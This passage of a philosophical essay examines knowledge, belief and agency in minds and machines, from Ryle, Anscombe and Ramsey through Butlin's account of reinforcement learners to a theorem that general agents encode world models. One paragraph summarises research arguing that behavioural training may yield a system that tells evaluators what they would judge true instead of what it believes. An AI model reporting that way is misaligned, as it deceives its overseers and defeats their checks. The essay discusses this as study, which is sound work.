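Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that we can use what we know without first deciding to consider it. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes to leave a room uses her knowledge that this opens the door, but she needn't think about it. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the obvious objection. An instructor could point at a swimmer and truly tell a pupil,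 "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil would then know the relevant fact but might still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that one must know the fact in a practical way. Critics complain that this addition is obscure, or that it tacitly reintroduces knowing how.

Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the practical way of knowing by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can carry out. This comparison fits the train-booking system rather well. With a browser, the model can turn "reserve a seat" into clicks and keystrokes that the scaffold will execute, but without one it can only describe them. A developer who removed the browser would then also remove some of the model's knowledge, which seems wrong, since a swimmer with both arms in plaster still knows how to swim. Pavese could answer that the model keeps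 its know-how as long as it would book the seat once it had the browser back.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney thinks both sides of the recent debate misread Ryle. Her puppy has learned to sit on command. He knows how to sit when she tells him to, and he knows that he should, but in this context those are two ways of saying the same thing. Nobody supposes that he also grasps a proposition. If Tanney is right, one should look at what a chess program can do and whether it corrects its errors, rather than search it for two kinds of stored knowledge.

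### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe also questioned the division. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, she held that people's knowledge of their own intentional actions doesn't come from observation. One of her examples is a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports about it. He knows what is going up because he has ordered it. If the builders put a window in the wrong place, the mistake is in the building, not in his knowledge. His knowledge therefore has the same direction of fit as the shopper's list, although knowledge would seem to have that of the detective's.

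Suppose a man is directing a building project he can't see, and the builders have gone home without telling him. Some readers of Anscombe think he would still know what he is doing, in a sense that doesn't depend on what actually happens. Ozaltun argues that they misread her, and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens, so the man lacks it. Davidson made a related objection with the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. The man doubts that he is succeeding, but if the tenth copy comes out legible, he made it intentionally without knowing that he was doing so.

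A Humean can divide the director's knowledge into an intention that the building should have a certain shape and a belief, based on long experience, that builders follow orders. Together, these explain how he can tell a visitor what is being built. Anscombe would object that this account turns his knowledge into a forecast about other people. The objection is stronger in the case of someone moving their own hand, since they don't seem to be forecasting anything.

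### Belief as readiness to act

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly someone believes something by how far she is prepared to act on it. He remarked that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run. He also imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the right road but could cross a field to ask somebody. Suppose that the wrong road would delay her by 60 minutes and asking would take 15. If she can't decide whether asking is worth the time, she must put her chance of being wrong at 15 in 60, so her degree of belief that she has the right road is three quarters.

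This calculation depends on her dislike of delay as well as on her belief. A walker with the whole day to spare might not bother to ask even if she thought the road was as likely to be wrong as right. Ramsey therefore keeps the Humean view that beliefs and desires contribute different things to an action, but he makes it hard to see how anything could have beliefs without desires.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson tried to describe something close to a pure knower. His "weather watchers" are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, who think about the weather and can't do anything. They appear to have beliefs, but Strawson describes them as having no dispositions to behave in any way, not even the disposition to act on their beliefs if they had limbs, which a follower of Ramsey might attribute to them. If they are possible, a tendency to act is not an essential part of belief,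 even if it is our best evidence for belief in animals and other people.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Anscombe began *Intention* by observing that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, whereas "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, the walk also begins with a kind of prediction. In *The Free-Energy Principle* (2010), he describes the brain as constantly predicting what its senses will register and reducing the error in these predictions. It can reduce the error by revising a prediction, which is roughly what happens in perception, or by moving the body until the prediction comes true.

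On this theory, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm. Signals from the senses show that the arm is hanging down. Normally these signals would correct the prediction, but before a movement the brain gives them less weight, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction. As a simplified example, suppose the arm is at 0 degrees and the brain expects it to be at 90. If the brain gives the senses nine times as much weight as the expectation, its estimate is 9 degrees, and the arm stays where it is. If it gives the expectation nine times as much weight, its estimate is 81 degrees, and the reflexes raise the arm to remove the large error between that estimate and the sensed position.

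Friston and two colleagues showed in a 2009 simulation that expectations could replace rewards. A car in a valley was too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it first had to back up the opposite side. It reached its target because its program predicted that it would end up there, without any reward for doing so. This might seem to remove the distinction between knowing and acting, since beliefs and goals both become predictions.

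But then why don't animals find a dark, quiet room, where nothing will surprise them, and stay there? Friston's answer is that animals expect to eat and move about, so a hungry rabbit in an empty room will soon find its predictions failing. For this to work, the rabbit must keep expecting food even when the room turns out to be empty. If it revised that expectation instead, its beliefs would be accurate but it would starve. Its expectation of food therefore works like the shopper's list, while its prediction about what is in the room works like the detective's.

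In active inference, the difference between knowing and acting depends on which predictions an organism revises and which it holds fixed and acts on. The weights that determine this can vary continuously and from moment to moment, so a prediction could be partly like a belief and partly like an intention. The theory also has trouble explaining someone who is certain that she will miss her train and runs anyway. Friston could say that her brain predicts that she will run but not that she will catch the train, but she still wants to catch it.

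### The division in artificial intelligence

The early AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes made this distinction in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), dividing intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part represents the world so that solutions to problems follow from the facts it expresses. The heuristic part uses this information to solve the problem and decide what to do. In a booking program, the epistemological part would contain the timetable and the effects of buying a ticket, and the heuristic part would search for a route. An engineer could correct the timetable without changing the search procedure.

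Even the part that only represents the world had to include many facts about action. McCarthy and Hayes had to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a person who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number. Researchers called this the frame problem. Language models lack the clean division that McCarthy and Hayes wanted, because the same learned numbers determine both which facts about trains a model can reproduce and what it outputs next. A developer can restore part of the division by keeping the timetable in a separate database.

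Allen Newell, another founder of the field, defined knowledge through action in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He began with a principle of rationality, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent to work out its behaviour by this principle. If a woman who wants to go to Pune walks to platform 4, we can ascribe to her the knowledge that the Pune train leaves from there. This holds whether she remembers the platform or has it written on a piece of paper. We have to know her goal first, however, because she might be going to platform 4 to buy coffee.

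McCarthy and Hayes could describe a store of knowledge before anyone had decided what to use it for. By Newell's definition, something with no goals and no actions has no knowledge. An encyclopaedia could therefore count as a store of knowledge for McCarthy and Hayes, but Newell's definition implies that it has none. The two accounts are still compatible, because McCarthy and Hayes were explaining how to build a system, while Newell was explaining how to describe one.

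### Can there be knowledge without belief?

Most philosophers think that knowing something involves at least believing it. An encyclopaedia has no beliefs, so a misprinted date changes only its text. On this view, and on Newell's, an encyclopaedia contains information from which its readers can get knowledge.

Karl Popper argued that a book of logarithms calculated and printed by a computer would contain knowledge even if nobody ever read it. He called this objective knowledge and distinguished it from the states of any knower. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that even a person can know something without believing it. In his example, a man insists he knows no English history and thinks he is guessing, but he gives several correct dates because he once learned them at school. Radford thought the man knew the dates, though others would say he only had them in memory.

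A language model resembles both the book and the man in some ways. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a reason to group it with the book. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Hattiangadi, who denies that these models have beliefs, would agree. But unlike an encyclopaedia, a model can also combine facts to answer a question that no text in its training data answers.

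Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, discuss an AI's beliefs without settling what belief is, by representing them as a causal model of its surroundings. In their example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and infers whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Its answer can differ from its best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. The training might instead produce a system that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge true. The proof can't show that machines have beliefs, because it starts by representing them as having some, but it does show that holding information is different from reporting it for such systems.

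Newell's definition doesn't settle what a language model knows, because the knowledge we ascribe to it depends on the goal we ascribe to it. If its goal is to answer travellers correctly, we can explain its answer by its knowledge that the Pune train leaves at 17:10. If its goal is to continue a text as the likely author would, we can explain the same answer by knowledge about texts alone. Of these two goals, only the second would explain why the model, given half a page from a flat-earth newsletter, continues it in the same spirit.

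Artificial knowledge requires only information that the system itself can use, not belief, so a language model can have it and an encyclopaedia can't. Whether the model also believes anything is easier to investigate once it can act. Suppose it tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 17:10, but when given a browser and told to book the last train, it always books the 18:10. Frank Ramsey, who tied belief to its effects on action, would judge from the booking that the model believes the last train leaves at 18:10.

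## Why call some learning systems agents and others not?

When the model books the 18:10, the booking is evidence of a belief only if it is an action by the model. A ticket machine with a jammed selector would also issue a ticket for the 18:10, but this would not show that it believed anything about trains. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought the difference lies in how a system came to behave as it does. As Butlin (2022) presents his account in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, action is behaviour governed by thought, and a system's thoughts come to govern its behaviour through learning.

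Dretske's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are in view, since pecking would not have been rewarded otherwise. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, or even that the bird thinks there is one in front of it. The next time it pecks, this thought causes the pecking because of what the thought is about. Markus Schlosser's repair of the causal theory required a state to cause a movement because of the state's content, and a history of learning is one way for that to happen.

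Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or an engineer could make it just as well. A thermostat has a state that goes along with cold and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that goes along with the season. Without the learning requirement, both would count as agents. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying by itself, and adds that an agent may need autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which the thermostat lacks because it relies entirely on its designer's knowledge.

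### A classifier that learns and pursues nothing

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it received a picture, output a probability for each category and then got the correct label. An algorithm adjusted the network's weights to make that label more probable next time. After enough pictures, a certain pattern of activity in the network correlated with pandas and caused the network to output "panda". The network learned this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas, just as the bird's visual state correlated with pellets. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its function is to label pictures, but a heart also has a function without being an agent.

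A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent. That would be no stranger than Striano's view of the thermostat, and Butlin relies here on an intuition that not everyone will share. But he also finds a difference in how systems learn, which is real whether or not we call AlexNet an agent.

In supervised learning, the system's answer has no effect on what it sees next. If AlexNet labels a panda as a skunk, the next picture is the same one it would have seen after a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect what it sees next. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level, received the pixels on the screen and the changes in its score. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a part of the game with many points, so DQN had to learn to make some moves because of what they made possible later.

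Butlin therefore amends Dretske's account. In his version, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. This process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about which inputs follow from which outputs must influence it, and that it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. The LessWrong post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly suggests that systems seem like agents when they take intermediate steps that they don't value for their own sake.

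### How a worthless step acquires value

DQN learned by a method called Q-learning, which one can work through by hand in a small example. Suppose a booking program starts on the railway's home page, which is state 1. Action A puts the traveller on a waiting list, which pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B logs in, which pays 0 and leads to state 2, where the only action is to book a seat, which pays 10. For each action in each state, the program stores an estimate, Q, of the reward it can expect from then on. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

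new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its current estimate for the best action in the next state, or zero if the episode has ended. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ determines how much weight future rewards get. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at zero.

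On the first pass through B, logging in gives no reward and leads to a page whose only action has an estimate of 0, so the estimate for B stays at 0. Booking the seat then gives a reward of 10, and its estimate moves halfway from 0 to 10, to 5. On the second pass, logging in again gives no reward, but it leads to an action with an estimate of 5, which is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The estimate for B moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, to 2.25.

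| Passes through B | Estimate for logging in (B) | Estimate for booking the seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

If the program tries A repeatedly, the estimate for A rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and never exceeds 1. After two passes through B, a program that picks the action with the higher estimate will therefore log in, although logging in itself has never been rewarded. With further passes, the estimate for B approaches 9.

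Haas's *Reinforcement learning* explains this kind of learning with a weather forecast. Someone who put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent on Monday, but at only 60 per cent on Tuesday, can correct Monday's forecast without waiting for Saturday. The program likewise uses its estimate for booking to correct its estimate for logging in.

With the discount set to 0, the next state no longer affects the estimates. The estimate for B stays at 0 however often the program goes on to book the seat, and A has the higher estimate as soon as the program has tried it once. An engineer would still call this Q-learning, but the program could no longer learn to do one thing for the sake of another, so it would fail Butlin's test. On his account, then, a system can be a product of reinforcement learning without being an agent.

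### Habit and forward search

After three passes, the program logs in because logging in has the higher value. It has no record of which page comes next. Psychologists call this habitual control, in which an organism or program learns a value for each action and chooses by those values. In goal-directed control, it separately represents what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and uses both to choose what to do. This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one that applies to a thermostat.

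Experimenters tell the two apart by suddenly changing the value of an outcome, for example by letting an animal eat its fill of the food it has been working for. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, goal-directed control adapts quickly to such a change, whereas habit needs new experience of the reward. The booking program would respond as habit does. Suppose that after long training its estimates are about 9 for logging in, 10 for booking and 1 for the waiting list, but the only seats left are now on a train to the wrong city, so booking one gives a reward of 0. On successive passes, the estimate for logging in will be 9, 6.75, 4.5, 2.81, 1.69 and 0.98, so the program will log in six more times before it tries the waiting list. A program with a model of the website would switch as soon as it learned that the seats were worthless.

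Butlin's example of such a program is the algorithm R-Max. It uses experience to fill in two tables, one of what follows each action in each state and one of the reward in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. Under Butlin's 2022 definition, both R-Max and the habitual program are agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he also argues that searching forward with a model can reasonably count as acting for reasons. R-Max represents the fact that logging in leads to the booking page. Given R-Max's goals, this fact counts in favour of logging in, and R-Max logs in because of it.

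In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, which is part of one of the five dimensions of agency he distinguishes. A person's motor system may also calculate the outcomes of possible movements, but she cannot reflect on these calculations, and they don't seem to be her reasons for moving. For Dung, reasons must belong to the system, and he thinks they do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Beliefs, in his sense, must be able to combine with one another and with different motives, and must change with new evidence.

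R-Max partly passes the test for beliefs. Its table of what follows each action would work just as well if the program had to cancel seats instead of booking them, and the table changes when the website does. But R-Max cannot consider whether the seat is a good reason to log in. Acting for reasons probably doesn't require this, since Larry presumably went to Gus for a haircut without reflecting on his reasons, and a small child who fetches a chair to reach the biscuits may be unable to reflect on hers. Dung offers reflection as part of a sufficient condition and leaves open whether it is necessary. His comparison with the motor system is the better argument, but it works because the person also has her own reasons, and the motor system's calculation isn't one of them. R-Max has no other reasons, and its search determines what the whole system does. Butlin's claim therefore seems defensible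 for a modest kind of reason that the system can act on but can't question.

It isn't always obvious which systems search. Researchers call a learner model-free if nobody has built a model of its environment into it, and they usually associate such learners with habit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers could predict from the network's activity at each square whether it would later push a box from that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked.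 The researchers could also steer the network into carrying out a different plan by altering its activity to represent that plan.

Training by trial and error had thus produced something like a forward search that nobody had programmed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of how such a network builds its plans. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter account of agency, in which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would result from its possible actions. The Sokoban network may have this ability, but the booking program does not.

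*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, another LessWrong post, objects to calling every product of reinforcement learning an agent, and compares researchers who do so to a detective who starts calling one of the suspects "criminal". The post recommends the neutral word "policy" until someone knows how the system works, and counts computation as agentic if it involves planning towards a goal that the system represents. By this standard, Bush and colleagues have found good evidence about whether one network is agentic, while the name of its training method was only a hint.

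### The right behaviour with the wrong history

Butlin instead looks at a system's history, because he thinks an agent's actions must be able to succeed or fail by some standard. Many philosophers of biology think that a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so, and that this history makes a heart that stops pumping defective. Training can create functions in a similar way by preserving whatever had the right effects. AlexNet's "panda" pattern has a function for this reason. But Butlin says that a whole system has a goal only if its training used information about how its outputs led to later inputs and rewards. The booking program has such a goal, so it fails if it logs in and finds no seats.

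On Butlin's theory, one system can be an agent while another that behaves the same way is not. Engineers could record what the trained booking program does in every state and use supervised learning to make a second network do the same. The copy would also log in first, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training only compared its outputs with the recorded ones, and would have gone the same way if logging in had not helped to make a booking. He accepts a similar conclusion about "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, which he says would not immediately be an agent. Many people will find that hard to believe, because swampman would act like an ordinary adult from the start.

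Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also emphasize practice. They distinguish abilities, which agents acquire by trying something and adjusting to feedback, from dispositions like the fragility of glass. They grant that an exact physical replica of a creature would have its abilities, but point out that living creatures lose abilities without practice, as a dog eventually stops sitting on command if nobody gives the command. A stored network's weights, however, do not change from lack of use. Butlin holds that a network remains an agent after its developers end its training, since its outputs still result from what it learned.

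A planner that has never learned is a harder case for all of them. Suppose an engineer fills in R-Max's two tables by hand. The program then runs the same search and logs in based on the same calculation. Butlin says it is not an agent, because a planner with a ready-made model has little autonomy. Dung likewise counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned at least some of the relations it uses, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer say rule-based logical systems have only dispositions like those of glass.

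This verdict is difficult to accept. The engineer supplied the facts, but the program works out what to do with them. In a larger task, she may be unable to predict what it will do, just as the author of a chess program can lose to it. If forward search allows R-Max to act for reasons, it seems odd that the same search doesn't count when someone has typed in the tables. Butlin argues against judging systems only by their reasoning in the moment, since neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of it, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. That is a good argument for counting learning as one source of agency, but it doesn't show that learning is the only source. In his conclusion, he requires dispositions that come from "learning or reasoning" sensitive to instrumental value. Unlike his official definition, this would count the planner as an agent, and it would still exclude the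 thermostat, which neither learns nor reasons.

### How language models learn

Butlin's test gives different results for different stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next word of an existing text and then receives the actual next word, so its prediction has no effect on the words that follow. For this reason, Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word it outputs becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose words for their effect on later ones. But its training gave it no chance to learn from such effects. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, which means learning to reproduce recorded behaviour. The people who wrote the texts mostly had purposes, so a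 pretrained model is a large-scale version of the network that copies the booking program.

Developers then often train the model on examples of good responses, which is again supervised learning, and after that by reinforcement. In the older form of this last stage, the model answers a prompt, receives a score that reflects human preferences, and the episode ends. Zhang and colleagues write the aim of this training as maximising the expected score r of a single response a:

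J = E[r(a)]

In the newer form, which they call agentic reinforcement learning, the model takes many steps in a changing environment, and the aim is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards along the way:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

The one-step form resembles a problem that Butlin discusses, in which a system must find out which of several slot machines pays best. The system learns from rewards, but its choice doesn't change what it faces next, so he doesn't generally count such systems as agents. Suppose a traveller writes "Book me to Pune on Friday" and the best response is to ask which Friday she means. If the training scores each response separately, this question gets no credit for the correct booking it leads to. A human rater might still score it highly because she can see where it will lead. But then the rater has recognised the question's instrumental value, and the model learns only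 that such questions score well.

One could object that one-step training has many steps if each word counts as a step. A response consists of hundreds of words, each of which affects what comes next, and the score arrives only at the end, so a model could learn to begin an answer in a certain way because of what can follow. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin argued in 2024 that this does make such chatbots sensitive to instrumental value, though only from word to word and not over a conversation. Whether one-step training produces an agent would then depend on whether words or whole responses count as the outputs, and on whether a model's own unfinished answer counts as an environment it interacts with, which is a rather loose use of the word.

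Multi-step training makes these questions less pressing. In the tasks described by *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal in ordinary language and a first observation. It then alternates between acting and observing, as the train-booking system does, and writes out some reasoning before it acts. It receives a reward only at the end, if the task has succeeded.

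The simplest method for learning from such a reward is REINFORCE, which makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above a baseline, such as the average, and less likely if it scored below. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a login test, scoring 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. In four attempts it reads the settings file first, and three of these succeed. Of the other four, one succeeds. The average score is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The attempts that start with reading the file total 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, and the others total −1. The model therefore becomes more likely to read the file first, even though the reward depends only on whether the test passes.

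This method keeps no record of which step led to which situation. Butlin thinks a similar method, Monte Carlo control, is enough for agency because it averages the total reward that followed each action, so an action's consequences still affect what the system learns. The same should hold for a language model that learns from whole attempts. A commenter on *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* says that when rewards are rare and distant, a system will earn hardly any unless it learns useful intermediate steps.

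Multi-step training is now a large part of building language models for such tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved its models' abilities as agents. Current coding and booking systems trained this way therefore have a much better claim to be agents under Butlin's definition than the pretrained models he discussed in 2022.

But passing Butlin's test does not make everything these systems do an action. A coding agent may read the settings file first because reading it led to success in training, or only because programmers do so in the texts it learned from. Butlin thinks that learners become agents gradually, as more of their behaviour comes to depend on the right kind of learning. To find out how far a language model has moved towards agency, researchers could compare its behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. The right kind of learning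 need not change the model's weights. According to the Sorbonne slides, Butlin's clearest example of an agent built on a language model is Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses those evaluations in later ones.

The developers of MiMo-V2.6 also released a smaller model distilled from it, as a starting point for others to train further. Distillation usually means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which is supervised learning. If the large model reads the settings file because doing so helped it succeed, the small one may read it because the large one did. If the small model had no other training in such tasks, Butlin would have to say that the large model acts and the small one only copies it, even if they made the same edits. The small model would start to become an agent once somebody trained it further with reinforcement learning or let it keep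 notes on what had worked.

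## Do action and knowledge depend on each other?

A small model that only copies a large one has never learned from the consequences of its own edits. But if it repairs software as well as the large model across a wide range of tasks, it probably needs information about what each edit leads to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought intelligent behaviour needed far less of this information than his colleagues assumed. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. He built robots in layers. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. If someone moved a chair, the sensors detected it in its new position, and no stored map needed correcting.

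Engineers have since trained many systems that perform a variety of tasks without an explicit model, which seems to support Brooks. But Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if a system is good at enough different multi-step tasks, its policy must contain a model of its surroundings. They call any system with this range of competence an agent, however its developers trained it, so their theorem could apply to the small copy too.

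### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the world as a set of states, with a fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. On a railway's website, the states might be pages, and clicking "Book" on the seat page might lead to a confirmation 70 per cent of the time and to an error message otherwise. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

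A goal is a series of subgoals that the agent must reach in order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. "Log in, choose a train, pay" has a depth of 3. A goal can also contain alternatives, such as "book a seat, or join the waiting list and tell the traveller", and its depth is then that of the longest alternative. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy, as a fraction of that policy's success rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

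The theorem also requires a finite number of states, at least two actions and some route from every state to every other. The probabilities must not change over time, the agent must see which state it is in, and it must always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It doesn't have to be rational in any further sense. For an agent that meets these conditions with n greater than 1, anyone who can query its policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most:

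|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Reading probabilities from choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to learn how likely the "Book" button is to work. We tell the agent to click "Book" on the seat page ten times, going back to the page after each attempt. It meets one goal if it clicks "Menu" first and at most k of the ten attempts succeed, and the other if it clicks "Refresh" first and more than k succeed. After the first click, the agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its only decision is which result to aim for.

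An agent that knows the button usually works will click "Refresh" when k is 0. When k is 10, it has to click "Menu", because ten attempts can't produce more than ten successes. It must therefore switch somewhere in between. With a true probability of 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, but the chance of more than seven is only 38 per cent. An agent with a failure rate of zero therefore switches when k reaches 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives the true probability. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the best one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and its choices only narrow the probability to around 0.6 to 0.8.

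Nobody would ask a booking system to do this in practice. But an agent that is competent at every goal of a certain depth must be competent at these goals too, and it can't be if its choices don't reflect the probabilities. Each attempt adds two subgoals, clicking the button and getting the specified result, and the first click adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an action that succeeds half the time, the theorem gives these limits on the error:

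| Goal depth n | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that achieves only one per cent of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it does so on very deep goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If one click in a thousand charges the customer twice, an agent with a depth of 51 and no failures could treat this as impossible, because the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability of a double charge.

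Agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a model. To get to the confirmation page in one step, an agent needs to know that "Book" is more likely to lead there than "Refresh", but not whether the chances are 90 and 20 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were.

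Some systems that take several steps can also work without a world model. The program that learned to log in before booking a seat, which Butlin counts as an agent, never had one. The theorem doesn't apply to that program because it pursues a single goal, or to Brooks's robots because they did only a few things. The theorem therefore shows that competence at a wide range of multi-step goals requires a world model, not that all competent action does.

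### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still worked well on average.

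For the agents with the most training, deeper goals reduced the error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but going deeper did not reduce it further. The remaining error was probably the agents' own, since they had learned each action in each state from only about a hundred tries on average.

Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. The Sokoban network, in which Bush and colleagues found plans that nobody had programmed, is better evidence for that.

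### Agents that toss coins or can't see

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" achieves its goal half the time, whatever the probabilities are. Its failure rate is therefore never above one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities.

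Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most seven successes in ten attempts" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, and the original theorem counts each as a separate alternative. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives, such as several successes in a row or a single failure. Suppose an agent never chooses the less likely option. If it would bet on seven successes in a row over one failure, but on one failure over eight successes in a row, the chance of success on each attempt must be between about 0.80 and 0.81.

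More surprisingly, the theorem still holds for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the right page and click the right button. It needs its knowledge only at the start, when it decides which result is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes admits that this is odd, and notes that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes. If every page looks the same to the agent, the best way to pursue such goals doesn't depend on the probabilities, so no one could recover those probabilities from its choices. Penalizing the agent for taking longer might also make the theorem false.

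### Is an encoded model something the agent knows?

Richens and colleagues say that the world model is "encoded" in the policy, meaning that the policy determines it. Someone who knew only the agent's choices could calculate the probabilities, as a surveyor could map a parish by asking a resident which way she would walk between every pair of houses. Ryle's villagers, who knew their way around their parish but couldn't read a map of it, would have a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, and doesn't settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

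An older theorem requires an agent to contain a model only in a weak sense. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, a principle that Chai and Railton still cite. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A heater that is always on would meet this condition in a room where constant heating kept the temperature steady, but no one could learn anything about the room from it. The 2025 theorem is much stronger because the agent's choices have to match the actual probabilities.

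The proof resembles Frank Ramsey's method of measuring belief, in which a traveller reveals how sure she is of the road by how far she would walk to ask for directions. Ramsey's method recovers the traveller's beliefs, which may be false, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent and so recover what is true of the world. They add that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model, accurate or not, if one assumed instead that the agent acts almost perfectly as judged by that model.

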